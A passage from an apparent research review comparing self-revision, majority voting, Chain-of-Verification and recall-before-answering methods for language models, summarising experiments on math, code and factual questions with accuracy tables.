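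Mirzaei made 36 comparisons with voting across the three model sizes. No method was significantly better than voting, and ten results were significantly worse. The paper elsewhere reports six significantly worse results, counting only the 1.5B and 3B models. Both counts use a correction for the number of methods tested on each model and question set. A stricter correction for all 36 comparisons leaves only two significant results: forced Reflexion at 7B and choosing among eight samples at 3B, both on MATH-500.

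A limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut some MATH-500 solutions short, which hurts a method with a single final answer more than it hurts voting. When Mirzaei kept only the 109 questions that every method had answered at 7B, Self-Refine's deficit shrank from 6.3 to 4.5 points and was no longer significant. Choosing among eight samples went from 2.4 points worse than voting to 2.7 points better, a significant lead. The remaining questions are easier than average, so this analysis isn't clearly fairer, but it weakens the claim that no method can beat voting at 7B.

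Counting only generated tokens favours revision, because it leaves out the computation a model uses to reread its drafts and critiques. Revision also takes longer, since each step depends on the one before, while a computer can generate separate samples at the same time.

### Choosing an answer or counting answers

Revision relies on a model's ability to judge its own work. The method with eight samples tests that ability more directly, because Mirzaei applied two rules for choosing an answer to the same samples. Under one rule, the model reads all eight solutions and picks the best, while under the other, a program picks the most common final answer. The table also shows the average accuracy of a single sample, in per cent.

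| Model and questions | One sample | Model's choice of eight | Most common of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 70.1 | 71.3 | 79.3 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 44.1 | 46.7 | 58.0 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.4 | 84.0 | 89.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 69.3 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.1 | 90.7 | 92.7 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 67.9 | 71.3 | 72.7 |

The 1.5B model's choice was 8.0 points worse than a count on GSM8K and 11.3 points worse on MATH-500. For the 7B model, the differences were 2.0 and 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

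The models' choices were also little better than random picks, and at 3B they were slightly worse. The smallest model picked the first solution about three-quarters of the time, which suggests that the order of the solutions affected its choice more than their content did. A different prompt, such as an instruction to score each solution separately, might have worked better.

The gap narrowed at 7B mainly because the model agreed with the majority more often. It chose a different answer on only eight GSM8K questions and 24 MATH-500 questions. When only one of them was right, it was the model 20% of the time on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. A model improves on a majority vote only if that figure is above 50%. These percentages come from very few questions, and a stronger model might do better.

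### A revision method that never revised

The published version of Reflexion retries only if the model judges its answer wrong. Qwen2.5-1.5B judged all 300 of its answers correct, so it never retried. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions.

On GSM8K, the 1.5B model with Reflexion scored 74.0%, 3.9 points above voting with the same small amount of computation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model never wrote any reflections, though someone who saw only that score might have credited them. Without reflections, Reflexion should have been the same procedure as giving a single greedy answer, which scored 72.0%. The three-question difference between these two scores gives some idea of how much scores can vary for reasons unrelated to the method.

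*Two Calls Beat Five Agents* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a locally run model wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, and then revised them. Revising every program cut accuracy from 95.1% to 66.5%, because the model repaired four and broke 51. A second version revised only when the model's confidence was low. Accuracy stayed at 95.1%, but the model attempted only one revision, which changed nothing. A selective method may therefore score well only because it rarely revises, so its results should include how often it revised.

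### Larger models and conflicting results

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) comes closest to testing revision against voting on leading models. The researchers tested Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 distilled models and Gemini 2.5, all with trained thinking on. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, they compared votes among up to eight separate solutions with chains of up to eight solutions, in which the model saw its previous work before each new attempt. Separate solutions did better, both on these problems and on coding problems.

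Asking the model to critique its answer brought no advantage over simply asking again. On AIME, a prompt that said only "Please re-answer." led to better results than one that told the model to find problems in its answer and improve it. On coding problems, the two prompts did about equally well.

Separate solutions still did better than revised ones when Gu and colleagues used a perfect checker to select the best solution from each group. The models therefore solved more problems by starting again than by revising. Revised solutions also resembled one another more closely than separate ones did, and Qwen3-14B sometimes repeated a wrong solution almost word for word.

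The comparison matches the number of solutions, not the number of tokens. Models thought for less time when they could see their previous work, so revision used less computation. Matching computation exactly might narrow the gap.

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found instead that models did better when attempts built on earlier reasoning than when they made separate attempts. This held in 43 of 45 comparisons across five open models from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 families, tested on AIME problems and GPQA with the same maximum number of tokens for each approach. With six attempts, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 when it built on its earlier work and 30.0% when it started afresh each time.

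The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt may account for much of this. A separate attempt that reaches the limit may end without an answer, while a model that continues its earlier reasoning can pick up where it stopped. The results fit this explanation. With six attempts, building on earlier work gained 7 to 47 points on AIME 2025, where solutions tend to be long, but only 1 to 12 points on GPQA. If the explanation is right, the gains come mostly from letting a model finish its reasoning. Gu and colleagues set no limit on thinking.

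Extra computation can't explain the gains in *CoRefine* (2026), which uses the model's confidence to guide revision. The method used a small fraction of the tokens needed for a vote among 512 samples, yet scored higher than the vote in six of eight combinations of models and mathematics contests. However, the tests covered only contest mathematics, and the method scored lower than voting on the contest where voting already scored 93.3%.

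*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) comes closer to testing knowledge because its tests include CommonSenseQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. It covers five open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, none of them trained to think before answering. Each model had a fixed number of tokens for reading and writing together, so a draft left less room for the new answer. With the smallest token limit, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 44.3 points across all the tests.

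Even in its best setting, revision raised accuracy by only 0 to 1.1 points on CommonSenseQA and 0 to 6.7 on MMLU-Pro. Voting raised it by 0.1 to 4.8 points on CommonSenseQA and 2.1 to 5.3 on MMLU-Pro, averaged over all settings. The two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable, because Nguyen and colleagues picked the best setting for revision after seeing the results. The figures do suggest that voting helps less on questions about everyday knowledge than on mathematics.

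### Replacing the draft with a meaningless one

Equal-cost experiments show whether revision is worth its tokens, but not whether the model used the draft. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, tested this by having one model review another's drafts. They measured accuracy under four conditions:

- *x*₁: the first model answers the question
- *x*₂: the second model reviews that answer and gives its own
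- *x*₃: the second model answers the question without seeing a draft
- *x*₄: the second model reviews a placeholder that looks like a draft but contains nothing about the question

The placeholder was two vague reasons and an arbitrary letter for multiple-choice questions, and an empty program for programming problems. The second model received the same review prompt whether it was given the real draft or the placeholder.

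The gain from the first answer to the reviewed one then splits into three parts:

*x*₂ − *x*₁ = (*x*₃ − *x*₁) + (*x*₄ − *x*₃) + (*x*₂ − *x*₄)

The first part is re-solving, which is how much better the second model does by answering from scratch. The second, which Ning and colleagues call scaffold, is the effect of the review prompt and the form of a draft. The third is content, the effect of what the real draft contains.

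In one pair of models, GPT-4o mini wrote the drafts and Gemini 3 Flash reviewed them. On the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond, the results were:

| Condition | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone (*x*₁) | 66 | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the real draft (*x*₂) | 173 | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash without a draft (*x*₃) | 178 | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the placeholder (*x*₄) | 179 | 90.4% |

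Accuracy rose by 54 points from the draft to the review. Re-solving accounts for +56.6 points of that change, the scaffold for +0.5 and the draft's content for −3.0, so Gemini did slightly better on its own than when it reviewed the draft. Replacing the placeholder with the real draft made four of Gemini's wrong answers right and ten of its right answers wrong. A difference that small could easily arise by chance.

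The researchers repeated the experiment on 451 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and 1,054 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They also tested a second pair of models, in which GPT-5 mini reviewed drafts by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. All the models ran at their providers' default settings, so some may have generated reasoning before answering. The table gives the three effects in percentage points.

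| Questions | Draft by | Reviewed by | Re-solving | Scaffold | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 mini | +14.6 | −1.5 | +4.5 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | +56.6 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Exam | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 mini | +4.9 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
| Exam | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | +30.4 | −1.8 | −2.4 |
| Code | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5 mini | +10.5 | +25.9 | −3.1 |
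| Code | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.6 | +42.9 | −7.9 |

On both sets of multiple-choice questions, only re-solving had a significant effect, so the stronger model evidently gained little from reading the weaker one's reasons. These questions need reasoning as well as knowledge, so they don't isolate recall.

The placeholder isn't perfectly neutral, because its arbitrary letter is right about a quarter of the time on GPQA. GPT-4o mini's drafts were right a third of the time on GPQA, so they gave Gemini the right letter only slightly more often than the placeholder did.

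### Weak drafts of code

Reviewing real drafts significantly hurt performance on programming problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved 86.0% of the problems when it reviewed an empty program but 78.1% when it reviewed GPT-4o mini's code. In one example, the reviewer kept a fragile way of reading the input that it might have avoided by starting over. For GPT-5 mini, the loss grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones.

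The largest effect is strange, because an empty program doubled Gemini's accuracy from the 43.1% it reached without a draft. Ning and colleagues suggest that the empty program encouraged the reviewer to write complete code that handled input and output properly. If so, many of the direct answers failed for technical reasons that a better first prompt could have prevented. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of flaw in an early test of Self-Refine. Someone who compared only the drafts with the reviewed programs would have seen a gain of nearly 50 points and might have credited the review with finding errors in the code.

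### Strong drafts for weak reviewers

Ning and colleagues also swapped the roles, so that the weaker model in each pair reviewed the stronger one's drafts. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Questions | Reviewer | Strong model's draft | Reviewer without a draft | With the placeholder | With the strong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 77.3 | 62.6 | 57.6 | 72.2 |
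| GPQA | GPT-4o mini | 89.9 | 34.3 | 30.8 | 57.6 |
| Exam | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 18.0 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 16.4 |
| Exam | GPT-4o mini | 41.7 | 11.1 | 10.0 | 22.0 |
| Code | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 59.5 | 52.2 | 61.4 | 64.6 |
| Code | GPT-4o mini | 43.7 | 28.2 | 26.5 | 51.6 |

The weaker models did better with a strong draft than with the placeholder in every comparison, and the difference was significant in all but one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on the exam. So models can use a draft when it contains something they lack.

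On the multiple-choice questions, however, the reviewed answers were always worse than the drafts. When GPT-4o mini reviewed one set of answers, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 57.6%. On code, review improved the drafts, even though both reviewers, working alone, solved fewer problems than the stronger model. Many of the faults in those drafts, such as the technical ones described above, may have been easy to repair.

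### What changes when one model does both jobs

No model in this experiment reviewed its own draft, so the results don't measure intrinsic self-correction. The formula still applies, but its first term changes. If a model answers the same question twice with the same prompt, its expected accuracy is the same both times, so the expected gain from re-solving is zero.

Swapping the roles made each of the four models answer every question twice without a draft, which provides a check on how much scores vary between runs. GPT-4o mini scored 33.3% and 34.3% on GPQA, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.9% both times. No model's two scores differed by more than 1.6 points on any of the three sets of questions.

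Solving a problem again from scratch can still produce a high recovery rate by chance, so a reliable rise in average accuracy is better evidence that revision helped. If the first prompt was as good as the second and the model had as much room to reason on its first attempt, the rise must come from the review prompt or from the draft.

Researchers could tell these two apart by comparing how the model does when it reviews its own draft with how it does when it reviews a placeholder under the same prompt. The content might well matter less than in the swapped pairs, because a model's own draft adds nothing from a stronger model. The draft could still help if it contains a related fact that makes the right answer easier to recall.

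### Facts recalled from memory

None of these studies compares revision with voting, using equal amounts of computation, on short factual questions that a model must answer from memory. None tests a model as strong as the best models of late 2026.

The results on mathematics may not apply to factual questions, because voting helps much less there. In Gekhman and colleagues' tests, the most common of 1,000 sampled answers was right barely more often than a single greedy answer, so revision would need to improve only slightly on a direct answer to beat voting.

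In Calderon and colleagues' tests, thinking before answering recovered many of the stored facts that models could not recall directly, so it would be a harder baseline for revision to beat. A fair test on facts would therefore compare revision with a single answer given after the model has thought for as many tokens as revision uses.

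## Checking facts after a draft, or recalling them before answering

A model can draft an answer, check it and revise it, or it can write down what it recalls about the subject before answering. Both methods take more computation than answering directly, and neither needs outside information. When a model checks a draft, its context already contains an answer, possibly a wrong one, before it starts to recall related facts.

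### Chain-of-Verification

Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, split the checking of a draft into small factual questions. Their example is a request for politicians born in New York, which ChatGPT answered with several wrong names. The method has four steps:

1. Draft: the model lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, Michael Bloomberg and others.
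2. Plan: the model reads its draft and writes questions that would test it, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. Check: the model answers these questions. It places Clinton's birth in Chicago, Trump's in Queens and Bloomberg's in Boston.
4. Rewrite: the model reads the draft, the questions and the answers, and writes a new list. Trump stays, while Clinton and Bloomberg go.

The same model carries out every step, without a search engine. Dhuliawala and colleagues mainly tested Llama 65B, an early open model that was not trained to think before answering. They used worked examples in the prompt to show it what to do, and it wrote its drafts without thinking first.

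One test had 56 questions of the form "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Each had about 600 right answers in a database, but the model named only three or four people per list. In the joint version of the method, the model writes and answers its checking questions in one go, with the draft still in the prompt. In the two-step version, it answers them in a new prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version also puts each question in its own prompt.

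| Version | Draft visible while checking | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Share of names that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | no check | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | yes | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | no | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | no | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Over all 56 lists, the two-step version cut wrong names from about 165 to 38, but it also cut right names from about 33 to 21. The share of right names doubled. Checking therefore made the lists more reliable but did not draw more knowledge out of the model.

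### Why the small questions are easier

Only about 17% of the names in the drafts were right, yet the model correctly answered about 70% of the single questions about those names. The two figures measure different abilities. To write the list, the model has to recall who was born in a given city, while to answer a checking question it has to recall where a given person was born. Encyclopedia articles usually give the person first and then the birthplace, and Calderon and colleagues found that models recall facts better in that order.

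The 70% figure may also explain the lost names. If the model drops a person whenever it gets the birthplace wrong, it will keep about 70% of the right names, or 0.41 per list. The three versions kept between 0.38 and 0.41 per list.

Checking had more chance to add facts in other tasks. Dhuliawala and colleagues asked 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, and supplied no source text. With the factored version, the share of the model's answers that were right rose from 40% to 50%, and the share of all the right answers that the model gave rose from 38% to 46%. The second increase is the study's best sign that checking brought out facts missing from the draft. However, the study did not compare the method with voting or other ways of using the same amount of computation.

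The results for biographies were more like those for the lists. A version with an extra step, in which the model compares each checking answer with the draft, raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4%. The biographies also became shorter, from an average of 16.6 facts to 12.3. Supported facts therefore fell from about 9.3 to 8.8 per biography, while unsupported facts fell from about 7.3 to 3.5.

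### Hiding the draft during the check

Dhuliawala and colleagues hid the draft because they expected the model to repeat any errors it could see. The results on all four tasks fit this expectation. The scores below are the share of names that are correct for the two kinds of list, and the share of facts that are supported for biographies. For questions with several answers, the score is F1, which combines the two shares described above.

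| Task | Draft | Checked with the draft visible | Checked with the draft hidden (factored) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People by profession and birthplace | 17 | 29 | 32 |
| Members of Wikipedia categories | 12 | 15 | 22 |
| Questions with several answers | 39 | 46 | 48 |
| Biographies | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The factored version also separates the checking questions from one another, which could explain part of its advantage. The two-step version differs less from the joint version and still beat it on both kinds of list. But the samples are small. On the birthplace questions, the two-step version removed about 17 more wrong names than the joint version, and two more right ones.

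For the Wikipedia categories, open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. With the draft hidden, 22% of the listed items were right after open questions, compared with 19% after yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no question contains the claim being checked, so the model sees part of the draft again. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT tended to agree with such claims whether or not they were true.

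### Newer tests without a search tool

Llama 65B is several generations old, and later tests are less favourable. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, ran Chain-of-Verification on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They asked for molecular formulas, crystal symmetry groups and formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). The table shows the percentage of wrong answers among those the scoring software could read, averaged over the four models.

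| Fact requested | First answer | After Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 21.7 | 18.8 |
| Crystal symmetry group | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Formation energy | 31.3 | 29.5 |

The method took four calls to the model per question and lowered the error rate by at most three percentage points. By contrast, when a program looked up suspect formulas in a database and gave the model the correct ones, the error rate fell from 22% to 4%.

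The difference from 2023 is probably due to the kind of question. A model can check a list of politicians by asking easier questions in the other direction, starting from each name. But the obvious way to check the formula of a rare drug is to ask for it again, which requires the same recall that failed in the draft.

Polat and colleagues conclude that the models did not have the missing values. This is plausible for rare formulas, because repeated sampling produced different wrong answers. It is less clear for formation energies, where picking one of eight sampled answers cut errors to 21%. The models could therefore sometimes produce a value that checking the draft did not find.

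Plain self-critique did worse on formation energies. It fixed 35 wrong answers but made 55 correct ones wrong, and the error rate rose from 31% to 38%. Some of that rise may not be real, because the scoring software misread one form of the minus sign. Polat and colleagues corrected for this in the Chain-of-Verification figure above but not in the self-critique figure.

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to run a similar check by themselves. The model drafts an answer, asks itself a related question, answers that question without relying on the draft, and then answers the original question again. It gives its answer if the first and final answers agree, and declines to answer if they conflict. The researchers excluded wrong answers from the text the model was trained to produce, so that it wouldn't learn false facts from its own mistakes.

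The table shows results, as percentages, for three models without trained thinking on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The models declined to answer the remaining questions.

| Model | Right before training | Right after | Wrong before training | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 | 74.3 | 22.0 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 75.0 | 14.8 | 10.1 |

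Wrong answers fell sharply, but no model gave more right ones. That was almost inevitable, because the model is trained to decline when its draft and second attempt conflict. If the draft is "The Stone Roses" and the second attempt produces the correct answer, "Oasis", the model learns to decline instead of giving the user that answer.

### Recalling related facts first

Methods that recall facts before answering are about as old. *Knowledge Rumination for Pre-trained Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used prompts such as "As far as I know" to retrieve stored knowledge in small models, then fed the resulting activations back into the network. With additional training, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy on CommonSenseQA from 68.7% to 70.3%.

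Yu, An and Schubert (2024), in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, tested a method that requires no training. One copy of a model listed facts relevant to a question without answering it, and a second copy used the list to answer. On three sets of questions about everyday knowledge, this method scored about five points higher than a prompt to think step by step. The three open models tested had 14 to 35 billion parameters and had not been trained to think before answering.

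Models trained to think before answering can do something similar without being prompted. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether thinking helps with facts that require no chain of deductions. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can all answer with thinking on or off. Each model has the same stored knowledge in both modes, so any difference between the modes must come from how well the model retrieves it.

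The questions came from two sets of 1,000 each. SimpleQA Verified contains hard factual questions, about 90% of which ask for a single fact. EntityQuestions uses the same four kinds of question as the probe study of small models, such as who wrote a given book.

### Reaching answers that sampling misses

The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are right, the estimate is

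pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* samples from *n*. A question with two right answers among 100 has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 19% and a pass@100 of 100%.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap between answering with and without thinking often widened as *k* grew. This suggests that thinking does more than make fairly likely answers more likely. If that were its only effect, pass@1 would rise, but the gap would close as *k* grew, because enough attempts without thinking would find the same answers. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, thinking nearly doubled pass@k at some values of *k*. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones. Thinking helped no more on questions labelled as needing several steps than on simple ones, though there were too few multi-step questions for a firm comparison.

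A high pass@100 does not mean the model can pick out the right answer, and some of the hits may be guesses. If a question asks for a year, 100 varied attempts could easily include the right one by chance. Lucky guesses are a smaller problem on EntityQuestions, where most answers are names with many alternatives.

### Meaningless text also helps

Thinking could help simply because it is long. A model can use the activations of every earlier token when it generates the answer, so more text allows more computation, even if the text contains no useful information.

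To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with thinking off, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

The model might also do better with thinking on because its developers trained it more in that mode. To control for this, the researchers kept thinking on but inserted the sentence only once. The model did better with the longer filler, so the length itself helped. For example, when asked what year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame, the model wrongly answered 2019 with thinking off. It was also wrong with the single sentence, but it gave the right year, 2018, with the long filler.

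On SimpleQA Verified, adding filler improved results up to about 2,000 tokens, after which they declined. No amount of filler matched real thinking over the full range of pass@k, but filler came close for a single answer. With real thinking, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% on nearly the same questions, so filler produced roughly three-quarters or more of the gain.

If a model like this answers a factual question better after revising, some of the gain might therefore come just from the length of the draft and critique. Older models may not behave this way, since earlier studies that replaced their written-out reasoning with filler found no benefit from the filler.

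### The tenth king of Nepal

The content of the thinking helped too. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Jitari Malla" when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra.

The researchers then took the facts from the thinking, removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, and gave the rest to the model as context with thinking off. The model again answered correctly. When they replaced the facts with filler of the same length, the model named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king. Recalling the first nine kings apparently made it easier to recall the next one.

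Gekhman and colleagues call this effect factual priming and repeated the test on both sets of questions. Another model extracted the facts from each piece of thinking and removed any that only restated the question or directly gave away either the right answer or the one the original model had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Flash then answered with the remaining facts either as context or in place of its thinking.

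Facts raised pass@k well above filler of equal length, both as a short list with thinking off and in place of the thinking. The short list recovered most of the gain from full thinking. On EntityQuestions, replacing the thinking with facts worked as well as the full thinking and used far less text.

Some of the remaining facts still mentioned the right answer in a different context, so the model may have found it by picking a name from the list. A stricter test removed every fact that mentioned the answer. The remaining facts then helped less, but still clearly more than filler.

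### False facts on the way to an answer

A model that recalls facts before answering may recall some wrongly. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in every sample. A hand check of 20 of its verdicts found no mistakes. They compared thinking that contained only true facts with thinking that contained at least one false fact.

| Questions | Right final answers, all facts true | Right final answers, at least one false fact |
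|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Much of this gap could come from the questions themselves, since a model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. The researchers therefore compared samples with and without false facts for the same question, using questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the accuracy of the samples with false facts against that of the samples without. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where a slope of 1 would suggest no difference. Chance variation in the small groups would also flatten the lines somewhat, so these figures may overstate the effect.

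Another calculation avoids that problem. For each question, the researchers calculated the model's expected accuracy if it answered with a randomly chosen sample, first from all those that recalled facts and then from only those whose facts were all true. Averaged over the questions, accuracy rose from 30.2% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 58.4% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. So even on the same question, samples with false facts are wrong more often, but the difference is much smaller than in the raw figures. Choosing samples this way also requires a search tool, so it isn't a form of intrinsic self-correction.

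A false draft probably carries a similar risk. If the draft falsely says that the Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a model revising it may recall related facts about the wrong band. Chain-of-Verification gets better results when the draft is hidden, which fits this explanation.

However, the audit does not prove this. Gekhman and colleagues did not insert false facts to test their effect, so a false fact may be a sign that recall was already failing rather than the cause of the wrong answer. Also, a model asked to revise is told that its draft may be wrong, but it gets no such warning about false facts in its thinking.

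### Comparing the two orders

Dhuliawala and colleagues did not test recall before the draft, and Gekhman and colleagues did not test checking after it. Their results can't be compared directly, because the two studies used different questions and models several generations apart.

*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a common test, although it does not include draft-checking. It compares direct answers, step-by-step reasoning and RECITE, in which the model first writes out relevant knowledge from memory. The table shows percentage accuracy on three sets of mostly single-fact questions.

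| Model and method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, direct | 28.7 | 51.6 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted reasoning | 28.3 | 51.2 | 17.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RECITE | 34.8 | 57.4 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 30.8 | 50.9 | 19.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 33.8 | 60.1 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, RECITE | 35.3 | 58.5 | 21.5 |

Writing out knowledge before answering helped Qwen2.5-7B, which has no trained thinking, but prompting it to reason did not. Qwen3-8B's trained thinking did about as well as RECITE, possibly because such thinking already includes recalling related facts. Every prompt also contained up to ten retrieved statements about the subject, excluding any that contained the answer, so the test did not measure memory alone.

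### Training models to recall

Developers mainly use mathematics and code to train models to think, which may not teach them the best way to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a small sign of this. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four reasoning models raised their accuracy on factual questions by an average of 0.8 points, but slightly lowered the mathematics scores of three of them.

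They then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with reinforcement learning on trivia questions. The model thought before answering, and its reward depended on its final answer. The table shows its percentage accuracy on new questions with thinking on.

| Questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Natural Questions | 30.7 | 34.9 |
| HotpotQA | 25.5 | 27.6 |
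| SimpleQA | 3.5 | 4.1 |

The model did best on the kind of question it had trained on. The gain on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, was too small to rule out chance. A model of this size may not have stored many of those facts.

The trained model did not clearly recall more related facts before answering. Its thinking grew only from about 94 tokens to 107, and it often just stated the right answer sooner. So a model's recall can improve even if it doesn't first write out related facts like the list of Nepalese kings.

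Ying and colleagues trained for the list more directly, by teaching one copy of a model to write short factual statements that an untrained copy used to answer. The reward depended on whether the second copy answered correctly. On questions that combine several facts, with no retrieved statements in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.0%. The second copy didn't change, so the gain came from better statements. But the first copy could include the answer itself in its statements, so it may have learned to produce the answer as well as facts that lead to it.

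## Experiments on why models miss or spoil their own answers

To correct a wrong draft, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the error and replace it with the right answer. It also has to leave correct drafts alone, or it may spoil more answers than it fixes. Comparing accuracy before and after revision doesn't separate these abilities, so some researchers test them individually, for example by telling the model where the error is and checking whether it can fix it.

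Most of the experiments use mathematics or logic, so their results apply only partly to factual questions. In a long mathematical solution, one wrong step may be hidden among many right ones, and the model has to find it. If a short factual answer such as "The Stone Roses" is wrong, the whole answer is the error, so the model doesn't have to locate it.

### Noticing an error in the model's own text

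A model may miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to catch it, or because it fails to use that knowledge. To separate these causes, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same error either in text marked as the model's own answer, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model replies to. In one example, the question was 1 + 1 and the planted answer was 3. The model ended its turn without comment when the error was in its own output, but gave the right answer when the error was in the user's message.

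Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy here is the share of questions the model still answers correctly. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but from 20% of the same errors in its own output, its blind spot is 75%. If it never recovers from errors in the user's message, Tsui sets the blind spot to zero, because the model may lack the knowledge.

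The test has three sets of questions: 286 trivial ones, 1,313 grade-school mathematics problems with errors written by GPT-4.1, and 448 harder problems with real errors made by language models. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without trained thinking and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Models with trained thinking had a small blind spot or none.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking off, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 56.7% to 90.2%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The word contains no information about the question, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. "Wait" always followed an error, so these gains don't show how often the word would make a model abandon a right answer.

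Tsui also looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Subtracting the average activations for errors in the user's message from those for errors in the model's output gives a direction that represents whose text contains the error. Shifting the activations towards the user's side of this direction made the models correct more of the errors in their own output. "Wait" hardly moved the activations along this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

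The model shows the blind spot when it continues its own text without being asked to check it, so the blind spot doesn't directly measure how revision fails. A revision prompt includes that request, and may have some of the same effect as "Wait".

In an experiment described in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, researchers planted a wrong value, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's thinking and told the model to check its reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated the wrong value in a user's message, a tool's output or a note marked as memory. With the memory note, Qwen2.5-72B explicitly rejected the value in 70% of cases, compared with 16.7% without it. For Llama-3.3-70B, the share rose from 0% to 87%. Repeating the value inside the model's own thinking barely helped.

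When the researchers scored the final answers instead, the differences were small and not statistically significant. The models often recalculated and reached the right answer without mentioning the error. So when a model is told to check its work, the source of a claim may have more effect on how openly the model rejects it than on whether the answer improves. Each test used only 30 problems, so it could have missed a moderate effect on accuracy.

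### Planted errors and natural ones

Experimenters plant errors so that they know exactly what the model should detect. But a planted error may look out of place to the model, unlike a natural error, to which the model itself assigned a high probability.

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested the difference on multiplication and small sudoku puzzles. They trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions that contained planted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. They then had the models continue solutions that stopped just after an error. Some of these errors were planted, and others came from a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

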